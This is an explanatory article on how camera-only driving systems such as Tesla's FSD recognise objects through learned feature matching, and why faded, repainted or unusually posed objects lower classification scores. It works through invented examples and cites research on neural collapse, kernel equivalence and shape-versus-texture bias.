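# How camera-only driving systems recognise objects by learned appearance, and why a changed look causes errors

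## What does a camera-only driving system do with an image?

A camera-only driving system senses the road using only cameras, without radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its software takes in video and controls steering, acceleration and braking. It identifies other vehicles, people, signs and lane edges from patterns of light, mostly using neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable constants. Engineers train it on example images, using a computer that repeatedly adjusts the constants until the outputs are close to the right answers. The network's response to an object therefore depends on how the object looks and how objects looked in the training images.

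Camera-only systems vary in how many cameras they use. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, ran three research systems in a driving simulator with a single forward-facing camera. A stereo system has two cameras a known distance apart. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance product on sale in several countries, has cameras all around the car. The design Tesla presented in 2021 had eight, according to pharath's transcript in *post Tesla AI day 2021*. "Camera-only" refers to the sensors that watch the road, so a system may still use other kinds of input. FSD's network also receives navigation maps, sound and the car's own motion, as Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in the workshop talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

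Engineers have traditionally organised the software as a pipeline. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. A single frame showing a cyclist ahead on the right can illustrate all five.

### From pixels to named objects

A frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the size that Fernandez and colleagues used, has about 2.1 million pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the software receives about 6.2 million numbers per frame. Many networks use a smaller copy of the frame. Dolphins, one of the three research systems, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. If software resizes the whole frame to that size, a cyclist who was 60 pixels tall becomes about 19 pixels tall.

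The first and largest part of the network turns the pixels into feature vectors. A feature vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents an image or a region of it. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number means. Regions that resemble each other in ways that helped during training get similar vectors. For example, the vector for the patch of image around the cyclist is close to those of other cyclists and far from those of bare asphalt.

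Smaller networks, called output heads, then turn the feature vectors into answers. One head may name the object, another may place a box around it, and others may estimate distance or label every pixel as road, kerb or vehicle, which is called semantic segmentation. Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, a recruitment page, describes networks for each camera that do segmentation, object detection and depth estimation. It says a full build has 48 networks, which together output 1,000 separate predictions at every time step. This description is probably old, since InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quoted the same wording when Tesla had gathered a little over 3 billion miles of Autopilot data, apparently before the company rebuilt FSD as one network.

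Two kinds of network need keeping apart. A classifier receives an image, or a crop from one, and must choose one label from a fixed list. Given a crop of a traffic light, it might choose among red, amber and green. It first computes a score for each label, a plain number that can be large, small or negative, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With scores of 4 for red, 2 for amber and 1 for green:

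p(red) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.84

Amber gets about 0.11 and green about 0.04. The probabilities add up to one whatever the crop contains, so the system also labels a crop of a red shop sign as one of the three colours, unless its list of labels includes "none of these".

A detector searches the whole scene and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. To do this, it scores many candidate boxes, nearly all of them useless, and discards those below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a cyclist in plain view who scores 0.62 appears in the output, but one half hidden behind a parked van who scores 0.41 does not, even though the network computed a box in the right place. Lowering the threshold would bring back the hidden cyclist, but it would also add boxes around shadows and litter bins.

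The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also distinguishes detection from classification. In a 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, it asked for the greatest distance at which FSD detects objects and the greatest distance at which it classifies them, each in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare.

How well either network does depends on its training distribution, the range of looks, poses and conditions that the training images cover. If the images come mostly from dry American roads, they will include many sunlit saloon cars but few or no stop signs crusted with snow. A scene's appearance matters more than its location. Elluswamy says that the first FSD software to reach China was trained without Chinese data, and he showed it coping with mountain tracks there. Tesla chose the clips, so they show that such generalisation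 can happen but not how often it fails.

### From named objects to a driving path

A driving system needs more than one frame to tell how objects are moving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) puts FSD's rate at 36 frames a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 83 centimetres between frames. Tracking software matches the cyclist's box in each frame to the one in the previous frame, usually by position and appearance. The system can then estimate the cyclist's speed and direction, and can keep track of the cyclist even if the detector misses them for a frame or two.

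A system with several cameras also has to merge their images. *Tesla AI Day* (kimbochen, 2021), a set of notes on Tesla's 2021 presentation, records why the company stopped making predictions for each camera separately and combining them afterwards. Predictions that looked good in the image looked terrible when projected onto a map of the ground, because every pixel needed an accurate depth. A large object could also stretch across five of the eight cameras, which left five partial predictions that were hard to combine. Tesla instead had the network combine the cameras' input and predict objects directly in a single view from above.

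The remaining stages use that map. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist and other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions, and control converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Kapse points out that the detector in a pipeline of this kind typically passes only a box and a class label to the prediction stage and discards the rest of the scene. For example, the image may show a cyclist glancing over one shoulder, about to turn, but the later stages don't receive that information. Mistakes in perception also affect the later stages. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

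### What each sensor measures

Lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 60 metres away. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It also measures how much an object's motion changes the echo's frequency, which shows how fast the object is moving towards or away from the sensor.

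Each pixel in a camera image records how much light of each colour arrived from one direction, but not how long the light took to arrive, so a small van nearby can fill the same pixels as a large van farther off. The system has to infer distance and speed from a second camera, from movement over time or from what the network has learned about how scenes usually look. *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing*, an engineering guide of July 2026, rightly calls the common claim that a camera cannot measure distance too broad, because stereo and motion can both recover real distances when their assumptions hold. For unfamiliar objects, the guide's important point is that these estimates are mostly indirect, and their uncertainty changes with texture, lighting, partial concealment, calibration and the novelty of the scene.

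Cameras capture the colour of a traffic light, the text on a sign and a police officer's gesture, none of which a range measurement contains. Fog, rain, spray and poorly reflecting surfaces shorten lidar's reach, while rain clutter and stray reflections disturb radar. But when a radar or lidar echo does come back from a strangely painted lorry, it gives the distance to the lorry whether or not any network can recognise it, an independent measurement that a camera-only system lacks.

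### Tesla's change to cameras alone

Tesla used to fit its cars with a forward-facing radar. In 2021 Electrek reported Tesla's announcement that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have one, starting with May deliveries. The Model S and Model X followed in 2022, according to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, and Tesla then began to phase out the ultrasonic sensors too. Some older cars still have a radar that the software no longer uses.

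NHTSA, the regulator, gives the same account in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), its closing summary of the first stage of an investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust. It describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras and their software to detect what is ahead and to project a path forward. The agency says that when Tesla began to give up radar in mid-2021, it also developed software to recognise when the cameras' view had become too poor, and sent it to existing and new cars as an update. Without any other kind of sensor, the system has to make that judgement largely from the images too.

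Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave at the time. He said that vision had become so good that radar was adding more noise than signal, and that cameras and neural networks should suffice because people drive with eyes and a brain. The first is a claim about measurement, and it could be true of a particular radar and a particular way of combining it with video. The second is weaker. *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* points out that human drivers also have a movable head, memory, a physical feel for the world and the ability to stop when unsure, and they still crash. The guide treats Tesla's position as a design thesis that nobody has tested in a controlled comparison. NHTSA may learn more from its July letter, which demanded everything connected with an internal Tesla document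 entitled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to the limits of a vision-only system, though the title alone isn't proof of those limits.

FSD is still mostly a supervised system. Tesla tells owners on its support page *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* that the features require an attentive driver and do not make the car autonomous. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that 1.3 million cars had the software, and that Tesla was also running robotaxis without a human supervisor in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

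### Modular pipelines and end-to-end networks

The five-stage pipeline is a modular design, in which separate programs or networks do separate jobs and pass results through fixed interfaces. An end-to-end design trains one connected system to go from sensor data to a driving path or to the controls. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 vehicle whose small network took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser range map, passed them through 29 hidden units and indicated how sharply to turn.

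The term "end-to-end" now covers several kinds of system, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In its narrowest sense, it means direct regression from image to steering. Most recent systems keep some internal structure, such as a view from above or a set of detected objects, but still count as end-to-end because training optimises all of it for the final driving task. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) similarly distinguishes networks that map an image straight to an action from those that also learn detection, segmentation and depth.

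The practical difference is in training. An engineer who trains a detector on its own corrects it whenever it gets a box or a label wrong. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy says that the gradients in Tesla's system flow from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each constant, so a poor steering command leads to corrections even in the first layers that handle pixels. The network keeps whatever helped it to drive like its examples, whether or not that corresponds to a named object.

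Tesla's FSD is an end-to-end system. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 replaced the whole stack in 2024, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Elluswamy describes one large network that takes in video and other inputs and produces the next steering and acceleration. The network can still output the vehicles, traffic lights and road edges it detects, and engineers use these outputs to trace a bad action to a misreading of the scene. This partly answers the common complaint that nobody can tell why an end-to-end system made an error, but only to the extent that the outputs reflect what determined the steering.

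Tesla is no longer the only company taking the end-to-end approach, though Elluswamy also remarked that every other company seems to be taking the modular one. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, trains a single model to turn raw sensor input into a trajectory, using eleven cameras, five radars and a forward-facing laser sensor. NVIDIA, working with Mercedes-Benz, runs an end-to-end model beside a conventional rule-based stack and switches to the rule-based stack when confidence drops. *Physical AI and Large Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, by deepdatamininglearning, describes Baidu's Apollo 10.0 as still modular, with separate perception and prediction modules. Tesla's system is both end-to-end and camera-only, but these are independent choices.

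The main argument for joining the stages is that the system no longer reduces a scene to boxes and labels between them. It still depends just as much on training examples. By Elluswamy's rough estimate, seven five-megapixel cameras and thirty seconds of history produce about two billion units of input, from which the network must produce two numbers. Among so many inputs, some will coincide with braking in the recorded drives without being the reason for it. His example was a network that learns to brake when tree branches are shaking.

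## In what sense does a network match against stored appearance?

The simplest way for a computer to recognise an object is to store a picture of it, called a template, and look for that picture in each new image. A modern neural network stores no such picture, but its last layer does arithmetic very close to template matching, using feature vectors instead of pixels.

### Sliding a template over the image

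Suppose the template is a photograph of a stop sign, 60 pixels by 60. A program lays it over the top left corner of the frame, measures how well the two agree, moves it one pixel and measures again until it has covered the frame. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that means about 1.9 million positions. A common measure of agreement is normalised correlation:

r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

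Here pᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image patch under the template, tᵢ is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the template, and p̄ and t̄ are the average brightnesses of the patch and the template. Subtracting the averages cancels a uniform change in brightness, and the division cancels a change in contrast. The result lies between −1 and 1.

This comparison tolerates a change in brightness or contrast better than a small shift in position. Suppose the template is a strip of four pixels with an edge from dark to light, with values 10, 10, 90, 90. A brighter patch with half the contrast, 60, 60, 100, 100, still gives r = 1. The reversed edge, 90, 90, 10, 10, gives r = −1. If the edge is one pixel too far left, so that the patch is 10, 90, 90, 90, r falls to 0.58.

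So template matching works well when the overall light changes, but poorly when an object's shape or position changes even slightly. A sign that is nearer, tilted or half in shadow no longer matches the template pixel for pixel, and the programmer has to add templates for other sizes and angles. That may be feasible for stop signs, which have a standard design, but a pedestrian's outline changes with every step, so the number of templates soon becomes unmanageable.

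### Scoring features against one vector per class

A classifier also ends in a comparison. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe the network in two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image into a feature vector, h. The last layer holds a weight vector, w, and a single constant, b, for each class, and computes

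score of class c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot product, w_c · h, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The network's label is the class with the highest score.

The following example uses invented numbers and a network that distinguishes two classes. The network has three features, which respond to an octagonal outline, a red field and white lettering, though few features in a real network have such clear meanings. Both constants b are zero.

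| | Octagon outline | Red field | White lettering | Score for the clean stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a clean stop sign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Weights for "stop sign" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8.6 |
| Weights for "speed-limit sign" | −2 | −1 | 5 | 1.0 |

The stop-sign score is 4 × 1.0 + 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 8.6. The speed-limit score is −2 × 1.0 − 1 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8 = 1.0. An octagon or a red field lowers the speed-limit score because the weights for those features are negative. The weight of 5 makes sense if the lettering feature also responds to digits on a white plate.

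The numerator of the correlation formula is also a dot product, taken after subtracting the averages. An ordinary last layer omits the formula's division, so its score depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. Doubling every feature of the stop sign would double its score to 17.2, while doubling the contrast of a patch would leave r unchanged.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, call the weight vectors learnable class prototypes. The word suggests a typical or average member of the class, and there is a condition under which that reading is right. Write μ_c for the class mean, the average feature vector of all the training images in class c. The squared distance from a new feature vector to that mean is

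‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h · μ_c + ‖μ_c‖²

‖h‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖μ_c‖² if all the class means have equal length. Only the middle term then differs between classes, so the class with the largest dot product has the nearest mean. A network whose weight vectors are equal-length class means therefore picks the class whose average example is closest. The two weight vectors in the example have nearly equal lengths, 5.39 and 5.48. If they were class means, the clean sign's squared distance would be 14.4 to the stop-sign mean and 30.6 to the speed-limit mean, so the nearest mean would belong to the stop-sign class, which also has the highest score.

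When class means differ in length, the largest dot product may not belong to the nearest mean. For example, if two classes have means of 1 and 3 on a single feature, a new image with a value of 1.2 is nearer the first mean, but its dot products are 1.2 and 3.6, so the second class wins. Setting each class's constant b to minus half the squared length of its mean would correct this, giving scores of 0.7 and −0.9. Training can find such constants but is not guaranteed to.

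### When class vectors become class averages

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks to test whether trained weight vectors end up as class means. They used three well-known designs and seven sets of labelled images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. For each of the 21 pairings of design and image set, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the constants, and kept the network with the lowest final test error. They then compared the feature vectors of the training images at successive stages.

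The important choice was to keep training after the network labelled practically every training image correctly. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is still above zero at that point, and it keeps falling as the score for the correct label rises further above the others. This late phase was taken to begin at 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images for ImageNet and 99.9 per cent for the other sets. The full runs lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data.

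They called what happened next neural collapse. The feature vectors of each class drew together until the variation within a class was negligible beside the distances between classes. The class means, measured from the average of all images, approached equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible, which for ten classes is about 96 degrees between every pair. The weight vectors turned to point in the same directions as the means. On test images, the network's labels also came to agree with a rule that picks the class with the nearest training mean, and the proportion of disagreements fell towards zero. The paper includes proofs that, once the features have collapsed to evenly spaced means, the best weight vectors for the last layer must line up with those means.

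Collapse did not always make the network better at new images. The median gain in test accuracy during the late phase was about 0.35 percentage points, but two of the three ImageNet networks got worse, one falling from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

The experimental conditions were also more favourable than those on a road. Every class had the same number of training images (the researchers cut ImageNet to 600 per class), and each image had one label. Driving data contains far more cars than horse-drawn carts, and most of a detector's candidate boxes hold only background. Citing earlier research, Koromilas and colleagues note that unequal class sizes distort the geometry and slow the collapse.

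In their own measurements, ordinary training stopped well short of full collapse even when the classes were balanced. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and estimated the number of independent directions in which the features of a class vary. Full collapse would leave none, but standard training left 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100. This measure ignores the size of the variation, so a class whose features had shrunk to a tiny round cloud would still score badly. However, a second measure also showed incomplete collapse. The average squared distance between a feature vector and the weight vector of its class was 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on CIFAR-100 after standard training, against 0.08 and 0.01 with a loss the researchers designed to compare only the directions of the vectors.

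They attribute the problem to the lengths of the weights and features being free to vary. A network can shrink its weights and enlarge its features by the same factor without changing their products, so training with the standard loss never settles on one arrangement. Fixing the lengths also raised accuracy on the full ImageNet set from 75.4 to 76.7 per cent with the same loss.

For a network in a car, it is safer to read a weight vector as a direction that separates a class from the other classes than as a picture of the class's average member. The stop-sign weights, for example, raise the score for whatever distinguishes stop signs from the other things in the training images.

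### A trained network as a weighted sum of its examples

Neural collapse concerns the last layer. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made a claim about the whole network. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that does keep training examples. It compares each new input x with them and adds up the results:

y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

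The kernel, K, measures how similar x is to training example xᵢ. The number aᵢ sets how much that example counts and whether it counts for or against. Domingos proved that the output of any network trained by gradient descent can take this form, provided the training steps are infinitely small. The result does not require the output to be a class, so it also covers a network that outputs a steering angle.

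The proof tracks the output for one new image, x, as training adjusts the network's constants. An adjustment made in response to training example xᵢ also shifts the output for x, and the size of the shift depends on how much the two outputs rely on the same constants. The sum of these shifts, over all the examples and the whole of training, is the difference between the final and initial outputs for x. The kernel is the part of this sum that involves both images. At each moment in training, it is the dot product of the gradients of the outputs for x and xᵢ, where a gradient measures how strongly an output responds to each constant. Two images are similar in this sense if adjustments that change the output for one also change the output for the other, however different their pixels are.

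For a last layer on its own, the calculation is short enough to do by hand, because the gradient of a score with respect to the weights is just the feature vector. Suppose the stop-sign weights started at zero. Over the course of training, the computer added five times the feature vector of a clean stop sign and subtracted twice the feature vector of a roundish red shop sign, also invented:

5 × (1.0, 1.0, 0.8) − 2 × (0.5, 1.0, 1.0) = (4, 3, 2)

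These are the stop-sign weights in the table. A new clean stop sign scores 8.6 whether we apply these weights directly or use its dot products with the examples. Its dot product is 2.64 with the training stop sign and 2.3 with the shop sign, and 5 × 2.64 − 2 × 2.3 = 8.6. The scores match because the weight vector is the weighted sum of the examples.

In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) work through a similar linear case. They point out that dividing the kernel by the two vectors' lengths gives cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Normalised correlation is the same quantity, calculated after subtracting each vector's average.

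The correspondence is looser in a deep network, and the main objection concerns the numbers aᵢ. A true kernel machine fixes them when training ends, so an example's influence on a new image depends only on how similar the two are. In Domingos's formula, aᵢ is an average over training that gives more weight to the moments when x and xᵢ were similar, so it changes with every new image. So does b, the untrained network's output for that image. Domingos concedes this in a remark and argues that the aᵢ still play much the same role. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence hard to interpret. They argue that the proof's exact result is that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is a kernel machine. This gives a long series of different kernel machines, each with its own measure of similarity, rather than the single one claimed in the title of Domingos's paper.

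*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) answers much of this objection for classifiers. Its method works with training steps of ordinary size. Within each step, it holds the gradients of the training examples fixed and averages the new image's gradient along the straight line between the old constants and the new ones. The sum over all steps reproduces the network's output exactly. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, the numbers aᵢ are the same at every step, and the steps merge into a single kernel machine.

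This requires the output to be the logarithm of the final probability and the untrained network to give the same output for every image. The researchers met the second condition by setting the last layer to zero. The drawback is that whatever made Domingos's aᵢ vary has moved into the kernel, which depends on the entire history of training. In a test on three artificial clusters of points, the kernel machine matched the network to within the computer's rounding error. For a small network that read handwritten digits, a close match required 200 sub-steps within each training step. Both networks were far smaller than a driving network.

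The kernel from these tests did not behave like ordinary resemblance, since its values did not follow the plain distance between inputs. On the artificial clusters, the network's predictions stayed stable and confident far from all the training points, in most directions. A high score from a network therefore does not show whether the input is close to any training example, whereas a program that searched a real gallery could report that nothing in it was close.

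### Do networks only interpolate?

Domingos concluded from his theorem that deep learning selects from features fixed in advance by the network's design, rather than discovering new ways of representing data. In his view, it is brittle because its performance drops as an input moves away from the nearest training example. If this account were complete, a camera-only system could cope only with scenes that fall between those it had trained on.

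The claim that the features are fixed is doubtful. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calculates how the kernel changes as training adjusts the constants. It links this change to the learning of representations and finds that the change disappears only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Real networks have layers of finite width, so training changes which inputs count as similar. Domingos's own kernel accumulates over the whole course of training and so includes these changes, which is hard to reconcile with calling the features predefined.

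Courtois and colleagues tested the claim about interpolation experimentally. They trained a network on 10,000 computer-generated examples to take the outline of a shape and return the shape filled in. A simple procedure solves this task perfectly by going along each row and switching between "outside" and "inside" at each crossing of the outline. The network's output overlapped with the right answers by 99.8 per cent on average, and it handled some unseen shapes that might confuse a person. On a still more intricate shape, the overlap was 51 per cent. The network had evidently not learned the procedure, but something that worked for shapes about as complex as its training examples.

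Other networks in the same paper did learn it. The researchers built a small network whose structure suited a one-dimensional version of the task and trained it on strips with 10 marked points. On strips with 20, its error was about one in ten million. But below a certain width, the network never found the solution unless training started close to it, and a slight change to one layer stopped the network from finding it at all. A bigger network with extra layers came close to the solution, but its error grew about tenfold from 10 points to 20.

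Another experiment bears more directly on the theorem because the researchers used plain gradient descent, as the theorem requires. Each input was a strip of 64 pixels with two lit, and the network had to determine whether the middle pixel lay between them. Copying the answer from the nearest training strip does not work, since two strips equally far from a third can have different answers. After training on 1,024 examples, the network classified all 2,016 possible strips correctly.

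The researchers largely agree with Domingos that their networks learn by similarity, with no guarantee that they will work on unfamiliar inputs. Their results are better evidence for this lack of a guarantee than for a general limit on what such networks can learn. The theorem applies equally to the network that got every strip right, so having the form of a kernel machine cannot by itself prevent a network from finding a general rule. The shape-filling network that failed was also trained by a more elaborate method, which the theorem does not strictly cover. For driving, the useful comparison is between 99.8 and 51 per cent. A nearly perfect result on test images that resemble the training images does not show which of the two kinds of network one has.

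### Matching image regions to words

In some recent detectors, the matching is explicit. An open-vocabulary detector accepts a list of names when it runs and compares parts of the image with those names, whereas a conventional detector has a fixed list of classes, each with weights learned in training.

*InterHier* (2026) describes the common two-stage design, in which a network first proposes regions of the image that may contain objects. The detector computes a feature vector for each region, then one output head adjusts the edges of the region's box and another assigns its label. A separate model, trained beforehand on images and language together, has converted each candidate label into a vector called a text embedding. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the region's vector and every text embedding, and assigns the label with the highest similarity.

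The invented example fits this design if the vector for the words "stop sign" is (4, 3, 2) and the vector for "speed-limit sign" is (−2, −1, 5). The clean sign's cosine similarities would then be 0.98 and 0.11. Doubling all its features would no longer change these values, because cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths.

The reference can also be a picture. *YOLOE-26* (2026) describes a fast detector of this kind that accepts text, example images or a built-in vocabulary. The survey of the field in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) groups such detectors similarly, by whether the user supplies text, reference pictures or nothing. A detector given a reference picture comes closest to the old template, but it compares feature vectors, so the object in the picture need not line up with the object in the scene.

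*WeDetect* (2025) explicitly treats recognition as retrieval, like looking something up in a database. Its image and text networks run separately, and the detector compares their outputs only at the end, which keeps it fast. The vectors for image regions can also be used to search older recordings for a particular object, and those vectors then form an actual gallery.

This lets an engineer add "horse-drawn cart" to the list by typing it, without training new weights. The image side still depends on training as much as before. If an overturned lorry produces a feature vector far from the one for "lorry", a longer list helps only if another phrase, such as "overturned lorry", has a vector close to the image's. All four of these papers concern general-purpose detectors, so they illustrate the principle but are not evidence of what any car maker has installed.

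### What the network stores

A network stores its weights, and it has far too few of them to hold copies of its training pictures. ResNet-50, which Koromilas and colleagues used for ImageNet, has about 25.6 million weights. The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, they come to some 193 billion numbers, or roughly 7,500 for every weight.

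Domingos describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples, meaning that all the examples contribute to the same set of numbers. Storage and comparison time don't grow with the number of examples. In the invented case, a stop sign and a shop sign were combined in the weights (4, 3, 2), and adding a thousand more signs would still leave three numbers.

Nobody could recover the stop sign and the shop sign from the superposition, because the same three weights could have come from countless other sets of examples. Large networks can hold more detailed traces. Domingos cites research in which networks appeared to memorise whole training examples and reproduce them. Even then, the trace is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no separate picture to find or delete.

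While the car is driving, the recognition network uses its camera images and fixed weights, not the training pictures. To find out whether it can recognise a stop sign crusted with snow, an engineer has to put such a sign in front of the cameras, or give the network an image of one, and read the scores, rather than search the car's computer for a matching picture.

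## Why does a changed look lower the match?

Most drivers would recognise a stop sign that is faded by the sun and partly hidden by leaves. A classifier computes a different feature vector for this sign than for a new one in full view. Its last layer multiplies those features by the same fixed weights, so the score for each class can change.

### How far a score moves

Write h for the feature vector of the clean sign and Δ for the change in its features. The new score of class c is

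w_c · (h + Δ) + b_c = (w_c · h + b_c) + w_c · Δ

The bracketed part on the right is the old score, so the score moves by w_c · Δ, the dot product of the class's weights with the change.

In the invented example, the clean sign had the features (1.0, 1.0, 0.8) for its octagonal outline, red field and white lettering. Suppose that leaves and fading reduce the outline to 0.4 and the red field to 0.2, and the lettering stays at 0.8. The change is (−0.6, −0.8, 0), and the scores move by

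stop sign: 4 × (−0.6) + 3 × (−0.8) + 2 × 0 = −4.8

speed-limit sign: −2 × (−0.6) − 1 × (−0.8) + 5 × 0 = +2.0

The speed-limit score rises because the octagon and the red field, which count against that class, are now weaker. The sign has gained no features of a speed-limit sign. If every feature except the lettering then drops by another 0.1, the order of the two classes reverses.

| Sign | Features | Stop-sign score | Speed-limit score | Probability of "stop sign" |
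|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.0, 1.0, 0.8) | 8.6 | 1.0 | 0.9995 |
| Faded and partly covered | (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Slightly worse | (0.3, 0.1, 0.8) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.45 |

The first change cut the stop sign's lead by 6.8, but the label stayed the same. The second cut it by only 1.0 and caused an error. Someone who looked only at the labels would see nothing wrong until the last step, and might then blame the whole error on a very small change.

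Losing detail does not always bring the wrong label closer. If mud covers half the lettering on the clean sign, lowering that feature to 0.4, the stop-sign score falls from 8.6 to 7.8, but the speed-limit score falls further, from 1.0 to −1.0, so the stop sign's lead grows. If haze halves all three features, both scores halve and their order stays the same. Whether a change brings the wrong label closer depends on the change's direction relative to the difference between the two weight vectors, which here is (6, 4, −3).

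The formula is exact for the last layer, which takes the features as input. The earlier layers determine how far paint or foliage moves those features, and no simple rule relates the amount of paint or foliage to the size of that movement. For example, repainting a large area may hardly matter if the network makes little use of colour. Researchers have to find out by experiment which visible changes move the features most.

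### Shape, texture and colour

Unusual paint changes only a lorry's surface, while lying on its side changes the outline the camera sees. Which lorry is harder to recognise depends on whether the system learned in training to rely more on surface or on outline.

In an influential 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock, and compared how networks and people labelled them. The networks, trained on ImageNet, mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people mostly used shape. Many researchers took this to mean that such networks have a built-in bias towards texture.

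Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. One of their objections is that the clock "texture" also included the clock's colours and parts of its contours, and covered the background as well as the aeroplane, so the network received far more evidence for "clock". The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

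The other objection is that a forced choice does not show how much a network depends on a cue. A network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree simply because the texture is more conspicuous, and still recognise objects well without it in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. They removed colour by turning the pictures grey, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and picked a category by name. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept.

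| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

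Shuffling the squares doesn't change the texture inside them, so it should barely reduce the accuracy of a network that recognises objects by texture alone. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid, which is good evidence that it was using local shape, the form of an object's parts.

The comparison between columns is less reliable because, by the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. But when the researchers removed two cues together, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour, which supports the same conclusion.

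Newer networks depend less on local shape, partly because of how engineers train them. The networks in the two ResNet-50 rows have the same design, but the second trained for longer and on pictures altered in more varied ways. EfficientNet and MobileNet stayed weak, so training isn't the whole explanation. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some modern training alters pictures in ways that resemble their own test, for example by blanking out patches, so a network may have already trained on something close to the test.

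The same ResNet-50 design also relied more on colour when the researchers trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images. They did not train it on road scenes, where colour distinguishes one sign or signal from another, so a driving network may rely on a different mix of cues.

A grey photograph is also a milder test of colour than an odd paint job, which replaces the usual colour instead of just removing it. In the formula, removing the usual colour moves a colour feature towards zero, while replacing it may also raise features that count towards another class.

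### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning an object changes its outline and the arrangement of its parts, and hides some parts. Networks that rely on local shape should therefore have trouble recognising it.

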